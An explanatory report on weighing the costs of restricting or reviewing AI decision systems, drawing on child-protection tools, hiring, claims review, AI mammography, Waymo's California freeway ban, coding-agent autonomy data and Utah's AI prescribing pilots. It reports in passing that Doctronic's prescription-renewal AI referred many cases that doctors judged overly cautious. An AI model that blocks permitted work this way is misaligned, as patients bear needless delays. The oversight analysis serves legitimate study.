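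Stapleton and colleagues also compared accuracy on the outcomes the tool was built to predict. The gap in accuracy between Black and white children was 5.8 points for workers with the tool and 13.6 for the tool alone. They could not tell which was more accurate overall, because the tool was ahead by 4.5 points in their original data and the workers were ahead by 2 in corrected data from the county. An auditor should therefore check that a result holds under reasonable changes to the data before using it to justify a rule.

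For a time, a technical fault made the tool in Allegheny County display some incorrect scores, which created something close to a planted-error test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

A randomised trial in Colorado offers stronger evidence that workers and a tool can improve on each other. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to child protection services. For about half the families, chosen at random, the teams that decided whom to investigate could see the tool's risk score. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before.

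The score was based mainly on a family's past contact with the authorities and did not include the new allegation, which the workers knew about. Their discussion notes suggest that the score helped them interpret the allegation in light of the family's history. Teams with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, without a detectable increase in harm. But fewer than 200 children in the trial were Black, so a modest increase could have gone unnoticed.

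The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have alone, both at preventing harm and at avoiding excessive investigation of Hispanic and low-income families. This estimate depends on statistical assumptions, unlike the fall in injuries.

The effect of overrides on bias varies by setting. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), a review of earlier research, contrasts child protection, where overrides may reduce racial disparities, with bail, where judges' overrides more often favour white defendants. The effect can also differ between judges in the same court. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges said they gave race more weight, while the best judges' overrides improved both fairness and accuracy. An organisation therefore has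 to measure its own overrides separately for each group before deciding whether to limit them.

### When the "right answer" is biased

All of these comparisons need a source for the right answer, and that source may contain the bias the auditor is looking for. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the Allegheny tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Removal is a decision by the child protection system, so it reflects how officials have treated families as well as how much danger children were in.

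This can badly distort an audit. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 children, 100 of whom are in serious danger. Officials removed 60 of the endangered children in each group. They also removed 20 safe children from group A and, because they watched group B's families more closely, 60 from group B. The records therefore contain 80 removals in group A and 120 in group B.

| Tool | Errors judged by removals, A / B | Errors judged by actual danger, A / B |
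|---|---|---|
| Predicts every removal correctly | 0 / 0 | 60 / 100 |
| Identifies every endangered child correctly | 60 / 100 | 0 / 0 |

An auditor who treated removals as the correct answer would approve the tool that copies the officials' bias and reject the one that makes no mistakes. The officials would also appear perfect, since the audit would compare their decisions with those same decisions.

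The same problem arises in hiring if "qualified" means that a manager later gave the person a good rating. If managers underrate people from group B, an AI that learns from their ratings will tend to underrate that group too, and the audit will count its errors as correct decisions. Hiring a random sample of the applicants on whom recruiters and the AI disagree would not solve this, because biased managers would still rate some of them wrongly.

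A better measure comes from people who had no part in the original decision. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm, although the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home. Hospital records have gaps too, because some injured children never see a doctor and doctors miss some abuse. But researchers can use them to check whether a tool that predicts officials' decisions also helps protect children. An employer could ask applicants to complete a sample of real work and have experts mark it without seeing names, CVs or AI scores.

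If no measure is clearly unbiased, the employer can use several and check whether they agree. It can also calculate how many wrong labels would change the result. In the hiring example, AI alone selects 140 more qualified applicants than recruiters alone. This advantage would disappear if 140 of the group B applicants whom only the AI selected were in fact unqualified. Experts could re-examine a random sample of those applications to see whether that many errors are plausible.

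### When restricting AI preserves bias, and when using it spreads bias

A restriction preserves bias when the human process has a larger gap than the AI would have on the same cases, and its gap is still larger when the employer uses a more independent measure of the right answer. In the hiring example, group B would lose another 180 selections each year that recruiters worked without the AI, if the same number of people applied. Letting recruiters use the AI but override it freely would recover only 60 of those 180.

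The employer still has choices besides a ban and full automation. If hiding names closes most of the recruiters' gap, the employer can start hiding them immediately. If the gap comes from overrides, the employer can require a second recruiter, who does not know the applicant's group, to review any override that rejects someone the AI selected. It should then measure both groups' results again, because the extra step might also discourage good overrides.

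Wider use of AI spreads bias when the AI has the larger gap, as in Allegheny County, or when it was trained on biased decisions and nobody has a better measure to test it against. It can also spread bias when an organisation adopts an AI that works well elsewhere without repeating the test. For example, an AI that is fair to women applying for technology jobs might be unfair to older people applying for shop work.

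Whether a biased AI does more harm than good depends on the people it would assist or replace. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci estimated that their tool would leave fewer women among the top applicants than hiring without AI only if it were substantially biased against women. The estimate assumes that evaluators would give a biased tool's scores as much weight as they gave the unbiased ones. It also starts from a human process that disadvantaged women, so an employer with fairer recruiters could tolerate much less bias in the AI.

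Even an AI with a small gap between groups can cause a problem that no single employer's audit would detect. Suppose qualified applicants from group B each apply to five employers. If each employer's recruiters decide independently and select 45 per cent of these applicants, only about 5 per cent will be rejected by all five. If all five employers use the same AI, which selects 54 per cent and always gives the same applicant the same answer, 46 per cent will be rejected by all five. For group A, the share rejected by all five rises from 1 per cent to 42 per cent.

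Real recruiters share some preferences, and employers can set different thresholds for the same AI, so the real difference would be smaller than in this example. But the example shows how an AI could treat the two groups more equally at each employer while shutting many more qualified people out of work altogether. Regulators could check for this by following a sample of applicants across employers that use the same tool. Employers can reduce the risk by reassessing some of the applicants the AI rejects without using its score.

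## Measuring the cost of delay and withheld use

A restriction can do harm even if it never causes a wrong decision. An insurer that requires a handler to approve every payment may decide every claim correctly but pay a valid one five weeks late, leaving a family to live with a leaking roof in the meantime.

Delay and withheld use involve three separate losses. Reviewer time is the hours that staff spend checking the AI's work. Waiting time is how long a case sits before anyone gets to it. Forgone benefit is what people lose while an organisation does not use a system at all.

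The insurer pays for reviewer time and can find it in staff records. Claimants bear the delay, and the insurer can calculate its length if its software records when the AI drafted a decision, when a handler opened it and when it took effect. A six-minute review may follow a five-day wait, so staff records alone would leave out nearly all of the delay. Forgone benefit is the hardest to measure because it requires a comparison with people who have the system.

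### How a queue forms

Suppose an AI drafts 100 claim decisions a day, and handlers must review each one but can clear only 80 a day. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after 20 days 400 claims are waiting. A claim that arrives then will wait 400/80 = 5 days. The wait grows by a quarter of a day every day, even though the handlers keep working at the same rate.

The average wait for closed claims understates the delay because it leaves out claims still in the queue. By day 20, the team has closed 1,600 claims, which waited between zero and four days, or two days on average, but another 400 are still waiting. Dividing the backlog by the number of claims the team clears in a day gives a better estimate of how long a new claimant will wait.

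A growing queue can make a worthwhile review wasteful. In the earlier break-even example, review gained about 15 per claim when the AI was wrong 5 per cent of the time and each review cost 6. If that 6 covers only staff time, and each day of waiting costs the claimant another 3, a five-day wait cancels the gain.

The insurer could instead review only half of the drafts. If it made this change on day 20, the team would have 50 new claims a day to review and time for 30 from the backlog, which would disappear in about two weeks. But more of the AI's errors would take effect. The table uses the costs and reviewer rates from the earlier example, and compares rules that have been in place from the start:

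| Rule | AI errors that take effect, per 100 claims | Wait for a new claim on day 20 | Gain per claim over no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | 2.5 | 5 days | about 0 |
| Review a random half | 3.75 | Little or none | 7.6 |
| Review the riskier half | 3 | Little or none | 15.2 |
| Review none | 5 | None | 0 |

The third row assumes that the insurer can identify which half of the claims contains four-fifths of the AI's errors. If it can, it gains as much per claim as it would by reviewing every claim without a queue.

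Hiring more reviewers would also work, but the insurer needs more capacity than the average day requires, because claims arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, where a team handles randomly arriving cases one at a time, the average wait is four times the average length of a review if the team is busy 80 per cent of the time, 19 times at 95 per cent, and 99 times at 99 per cent. A manager who tries to keep reviewers busy every minute will therefore make claimants wait much longer.

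### When delegation moves the work

Using AI for one step can add work to the next. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one.

This could still save time overall. Suppose a recruiter takes 20 minutes to interview an applicant, and reviewing the interview takes another 5. If an AI conducts the interview instead and the review takes 10 minutes, the staff time per applicant falls from 25 minutes to 10. But if interviewers and reviewers are different people, each reviewer can handle only 48 interviews in an eight-hour day instead of 96. Unless the firm moves some interviewers to reviewing, it will have idle interviewers and a growing queue of interviews to review.

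An organisation should measure staff time at every step, along with the total time from application to decision. If it measures only the step that the AI took over, it will overstate the time saved.

### What breast screening gains from AI

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply (Lund University, 2026). Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce this work. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. The AI marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test the AI alone.

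The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates and the reduction in reading work come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

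| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work | 44% less | – |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20 per cent. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI-supported method passed because the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.20.

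This result makes it unlikely that AI-supported reading raises the interval cancer rate by more than 18 per cent. It does not show that AI-supported reading lowers the rate, because the difference is about 11 women and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). It also does not show that the two methods are equal, since the true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The same data would have failed a test with a 15 per cent margin, so the conclusion also depends on the margin chosen.

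The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78 per cent. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The position paper considers this unlikely for most of them, because they were mainly small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

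A screening programme can use these results to estimate what it gives up by keeping double reading. For 100,000 women a year, double reading takes 200,000 readings. AI support would save about 88,000 of those and find about 140 more cancers at screening. The best estimate for interval cancers is 21 fewer, but the range is from 62 fewer to 32 more. The programme therefore has to weigh a large and fairly certain saving in radiologists' time against a small risk of more missed cancers.

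### The price of waiting for proof

Women joined the MASAI trial between April 2021 and December 2022, but the final results appeared in January 2026. Much of that delay was unavoidable, because researchers had to wait two years to see which women developed an interval cancer. A programme that screened 100,000 women a year and waited for the final results would have done more than 250,000 extra readings between the end of enrolment and publication.

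The decision to wait may still have been reasonable, because in 2022 nobody knew whether radiologists with AI support would miss more cancers. An auditor should judge that decision by what the programme could have known at the time, and separately report what was lost by waiting, as assessed in hindsight.

Before the final results, programmes also had an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, with a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent in both groups. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance. A programme could have used these results to justify a limited trial of its own, which would have saved some reading work and produced more evidence on interval cancers.

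By the time a long trial ends, its results may describe an old version of the AI. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were 44.5 and 45.0 per cent, so the upgrade did not help with them.

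### RAND's model of waiting for safer cars

A long wait for driverless cars could lead to many more road deaths, but the estimates depend on guesses about the future. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. The model compares annual road deaths in a future with driverless cars and in one without them.

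The number of lives driverless cars save in a year is roughly the number of deaths expected without them, multiplied by the share of miles they drive and by how much safer they are than human drivers. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that level, driverless cars that are 10 per cent safer than people and drive 10 per cent of all miles would save 370 lives a year. If they were 90 per cent safer and drove 80 per cent of miles, they would save about 26,600. Most of the benefit comes after years of growth and improvement, so a late start postpones the years in which the cars save the most lives.

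RAND illustrates this with two scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, self-driving cars are about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, partly because they learn from the miles they drive. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios and found that early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most.

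*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that users of the model supply their own assumptions about how quickly people will adopt the cars and how quickly the cars will improve, so these scenarios are not forecasts. The early scenario starts with cars that are safer than human drivers on average, so it offers little guidance on a car that may be more dangerous than human drivers in a particular situation.

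Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. She thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Later events support her concern. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programmes at Uber and Cruise. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. A restriction that prevents such a crash may therefore save more lives than would have been lost in the crash itself. When RAND published the model, Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

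### A safe record and a freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, has a much better safety record than human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate in the same areas was 3.77, so Waymo's was 82 per cent lower. The human rate is adjusted upward for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, but without that adjustment Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower. Teoh and colleagues, who work for an institute funded by insurers, read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 themselves and found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

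In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car seemed to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May. The ban took effect on 11 November and will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

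According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo emphasised that the incidents near the construction site caused no collisions or injuries. The company also paused freeway rides in other states while it evaluated the cars' performance.

### Why the average cannot settle the dispute

The 82 per cent reduction may not show that the ban is an over-restriction, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways. Waymo says its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Teoh and colleagues also left freeways out, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period.

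The result for streets may not carry over to freeways, because the crashes are different. Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Collisions between vehicles at intersections made up 389 of that difference, and freeways are built to avoid intersections. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer of these collisions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of 56.7 million Waymo miles that also found the largest reduction at intersections.

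Human drivers' safety record is also harder to beat on freeways. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes the company's own finding that human drivers' rate of fatal crashes per mile is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways.

Even an average that included freeways could hide a serious problem there. Suppose a fleet drives 95 million miles on streets and 5 million on freeways, with these invented injury crash rates:

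| | Human crashes per million miles | Fleet crashes per million miles | Human crashes over the same distance | Fleet crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | 4.0 | 0.7 | 380 | 66.5 |
| Freeways | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| All roads | 3.9 | 0.8 | 387.5 | 81.5 |

The fleet has 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but on freeways it is twice as dangerous as they are. It drives nearly all of its miles on streets, so the overall figure mostly reflects street driving.

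Crash rates also leave out the hazard that led to the ban. A car that drives into a construction closure and hits nobody does not count as a crash, but it may have put workers in danger. Such incidents are a warning of rare, severe harm.

### What data would settle it

To judge the ban, the DMV would need to know how the cars compare with people on freeways, how often they enter closures, and how dangerous that is. Suppose driverless cars would travel 2 million freeway miles a month in California, and that human drivers would otherwise drive those miles and have 1.5 injury crashes per million. Suppose also that the cars would enter four construction closures a month. The table shows how dangerous each entry must be for the ban to prevent as many injury crashes as it causes:

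| Driverless injury crashes per million freeway miles, outside closures | Extra injury crashes a month because of the ban | Break-even chance of an injury crash per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 1.5 or more | None | Any chance justifies the ban |

If the cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban is hard to justify on these figures, unless crashes in closures are far more serious than other crashes. If the cars are only slightly safer, even a modest risk to workers is enough to justify it. The dispute therefore depends on a freeway crash rate that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to estimate precisely.

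The benchmark should come from human drivers on the same freeways at the same times of day. Awan reports that Waymo's cars drive about four times as large a share of their miles overnight as people do, and that human crash rates rise sharply after midnight. A comparison with the average freeway driver would therefore be unfair to Waymo.

Researchers also need to know what passengers do during the ban. If they ride in human-driven cars on the freeway, the comparison in the table is the right one. If Waymo takes them by surface streets instead, the harm from the ban includes longer journeys and any crashes on those streets.

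Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. On surface streets, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. If their freeway rate is half that, Waymo's cars would need to drive about 30 million freeway miles without such a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are safer.

Construction closures can provide evidence sooner. Waymo could count both the closures its cars encounter and the closures they enter, because the number of entries alone does not show how often the cars make this mistake. If the updated software handled 300 varied closures without a mistake, the DMV could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. Human drivers also enter closures by mistake, so the DMV should compare the cars' error rate with theirs.

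Waymo can still collect this evidence during the ban. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo is still testing cars on freeways with trained specialists on board. When a specialist takes control near a closure, Waymo should record the event and use a simulation to estimate whether the car would have entered the closure. Otherwise, the specialists' interventions will hide the errors the DMV needs to know about.

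## Revising restrictions as models change

Waymo can end California's freeway ban by showing that it has fixed the problem. A restriction without such a condition can stay in force long after the reason for it has gone.

### How a sound rule becomes a costly one

Suppose the insurer makes handlers approve every payment because its AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. This is a good rule with the costs in the earlier break-even example, because review pays for itself above an error rate of about 2 per cent. Over the next 18 months, the AI's supplier releases three new versions and the error rate falls to 1 per cent. The unchanged rule now loses the insurer about 5 per claim.

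Handlers are unlikely to notice that the rule now causes more errors than it prevents. In every 1,000 claims, they still catch about five of the AI's errors, and each catch looks like proof that the rule works. They also reverse about 20 correct answers, but no one sees these mistakes unless someone audits the overrides.

People's beliefs about an AI can go out of date in the same way. The AI was wrong 80 times a month, and the water-damage handler overrode it 60 times. If a new version is wrong 20 times a month and she still overrides it 60 times out of habit, at least 40 of her overrides reject correct answers.

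Results that include human corrections also hide changes in the AI, which Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls masking. In one of Azevedo's calculations, an AI is right 67 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 70 per cent of its errors, so 90 per cent of the finished work is right. Anyone who saw only the finished work would badly overrate the AI. Masking also hides improvement, because if the AI's accuracy rose from 67 to 90 per cent, the finished work would improve only from 90 to 97 per cent. Azevedo therefore bases an AI's authority on its answers before correction. If a ban keeps the AI from answering at all, the insurer can get those answers by running it silently.

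### Does unused autonomy show over-restriction?

Coding agents offer some evidence on how quickly people loosen their own rules. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the default was still to ask for approval of each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

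Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but not every interruption corrects a mistake. Users supplied missing context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, while in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites the longest 0.1 per cent of turns, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests that the existing models could already have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3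 per session.

None of this proves over-restriction, which requires a net loss. Anthropic compares the 45 minutes with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. The five hours measure how hard a task is for a person, while the 45 minutes measure how long the agent ran, and an agent might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. METR's estimate is also for a success rate of 50 per cent, and it is hardly too cautious to supervise work closely when it fails half the time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but a short turn may reflect a small request, such as a one-line fix, rather than a restriction.

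The rise in automatic approval is equally hard to interpret. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, and some of the rise may come from users changing a default setting they disliked. It could also be over-reliance, because the study does not report whether automatically approved sessions went wrong more often than others. Among developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, but the difference could mean that people restrict agents too much on simple tasks and too little on complex ones.

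To test for over-restriction, researchers could randomly assign users to two groups, give both similar tasks, and require only one group to approve each action. They would then compare the finished work, the harm done and the time users spent. Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That advice needs less proof than such a test would provide. Anthropic's later experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, supports the advice, though the company has a commercial interest in it.

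### An owner, a date and a result that would change the rule

An organisation that records why it imposed a restriction can add what would end it. For an approval rule on storm-damage claims, the record might be:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Restriction | A handler approves every storm-damage payment |
| Reason | The AI was wrong on 5 per cent of claims audited in March |
| Owner | The head of property claims |
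| Review date | 1 September, or before any change to the AI, whichever is earlier |
| Loosen if | An audit shows with 95 per cent confidence that the AI's own error rate is below 2 per cent |
| Tighten if | The error rate exceeds 10 per cent, or the AI proposes a wrong payment of more than 50,000 |

The insurer should set the last two entries before it sees any results. Otherwise, managers can find a reason to keep a rule they like or drop one they dislike. The rule's owner should answer for both over-reliance and over-restriction, because a compliance officer judged only on AI incidents has nothing to gain from loosening a rule.

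The insurer also has to decide what happens if nobody acts by the review date. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period, by agreement with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the period as one to three years. If nobody renews the agreement, the original restriction applies again. The insurer could instead let a restriction lapse unless its owner renews it. That suits rules against small, reversible errors, but a rule against a rare catastrophe should stay until someone has examined it.

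Every change to the AI needs a new test, including a change to its instructions or to the threshold for referring a case to a person. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford health policy professor Michelle Mello warned that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny.

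A new version can be better overall and still do worse where it matters most. Suppose the insurer lets its AI decide 800 burst-pipe claims a month without review, while handlers check the 200 slow-leak claims and catch half of the errors:

| Errors a month | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Burst-pipe claims, no review | 16 | 32 |
| Slow-leak claims, before review | 64 | 30 |
| All AI errors | 80 | 62 |
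| Errors that take effect | 48 | 47 |

The new version makes 18 fewer errors, but customers hardly benefit, because it has become worse at the claims that nobody checks. The insurer should therefore test each type of claim separately. It can run both versions on the same past claims to make differences easier to detect, and add recent claims in case the work has changed.

### Loosening in stages

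In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes skin treatments for mild to moderate acne, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes its three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
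| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

To reach the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets that include 95 per cent agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. It also needs written approval from the state.

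A record without errors only sets a probable upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so someone who has seen no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 3 per cent after 100 cases without an error and about 0.6 per cent after 500.

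The 3 rises to about 4.7 if the audit finds one error and 6.3 if it finds two. To show an error rate below 2 per cent, the insurer needs 150 cases if none contains an error, about 240 if one does, and about 315 if two do. It should fix the number of cases in advance, because someone who keeps checking cases until the result looks good enough will pass too many bad systems.

The same formula gives the chance that Nolla would see no serious adverse events:

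| True rate of serious adverse events | None in 100 patients | None in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost never |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

A target of zero serious harms does not depend on how patients would fare without the AI. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of meeting the target over its first 100 patients. A system that seriously harmed one in 1,000 would have about a 39 per cent chance of missing it by the 500th patient, even if doctors working alone seriously harmed patients more often.

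In the first stage, doctors can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone, so the number of adverse events reflects the AI and two doctors together. The agreement rate is better evidence about the AI itself, but it is imprecise. If the doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 per cent.

The monthly sample in the third stage can reveal whether the AI has become worse, but only slowly. If Nolla issued 300 prescriptions a month, a doctor would review 30. If an update raised the AI's error rate from 1 to 5 per cent, the next sample would still have a 21 per cent chance of containing no errors. After any update, a company should therefore review every case for a while before it returns to sampling. It should also report the random sample separately from cases with side effects, because mixing them would make the error rate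 look too high.

### Counting both errors in Utah's other pilot

Nolla's published targets do not limit how often the AI may refer patients to a clinician unnecessarily. Utah has published figures on both kinds of error for an older pilot. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has used AI to handle requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. During the first five months, TechTarget reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and with 69 per cent of the referrals. For every 1,000 cases, that means:

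| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65, wanted more information |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 193 | 87, thought it overly cautious |

Needless referrals outnumbered questionable renewals. State officials welcomed this caution in a new system and said they were in no hurry to reduce it. They may be right, but they could not yet weigh the burden on patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence on benefits, because the office had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

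Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher agreement figure for renewals, 97 per cent, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer check would also send the second doctor a random sample of the renewals that the first had approved. The published results came from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The State of Utah also reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The rate at which doctors agree with each other is a more useful benchmark than a fixed 95 per cent, which they may not reach themselves.

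One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless referrals but might also add unsafe renewals, so the state should treat such tuning as a change to the AI and require a new test for both problems.

It also matters which requests the percentages cover. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, citing data that journalists obtained from the state. That is about a quarter, far below the 72 per cent of cases in which the AI recommended renewal. The figures cover different periods and may count different things, but a reader who saw only the 72 per cent would probably overestimate how many patients the AI had served.

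Doctronic's review stages also show why it matters whether each group of medicines is tested separately or all are tested together. Nonalgorithmic describes review before renewal for the first 250 requests in each group, then review afterwards for the next 1,000. If there are no errors in 250 requests for one group, its error rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. If the 250 requests were instead spread evenly over ten groups, each would have only 25, and even with no errors, the rate in any one group could still be about 12 per cent.

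The American College of Physicians wants Utah's medical licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. Independent validation would solve the problem of a company's doctors judging its own product. But the condition needs a number, such as a maximum error rate, or nobody can tell when a company has met it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that in staged pilots human review becomes occasional rather than continuous. This weakness is serious if the AI can change between reviews, but less so if full review resumes after every change.

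### Why reviewers catch less as AI improves

In continuous review, people find it hard to stay alert for errors that almost never occur. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to check an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable.

A simple example shows why. Suppose careful review takes effort that a handler values at 6 per claim, she catches half of the AI's errors, and the insurer pays her a bonus for each one. To make the effort worthwhile, the bonus would have to be:

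| AI wrong | Reviews per error caught | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 240 |
| 1% | 200 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 12,000 |

If an error costs the insurer 1,000, the bonus stops being worth paying once the AI errs only 1 per cent of the time. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational manager may then delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. They see more promise in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check.

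The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found this loss of attention among 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua randomly gave them an AI that was about 99, 85 or 75 per cent accurate, or no AI, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI did better than those with the 85 per cent one. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to select the AI's choice automatically.

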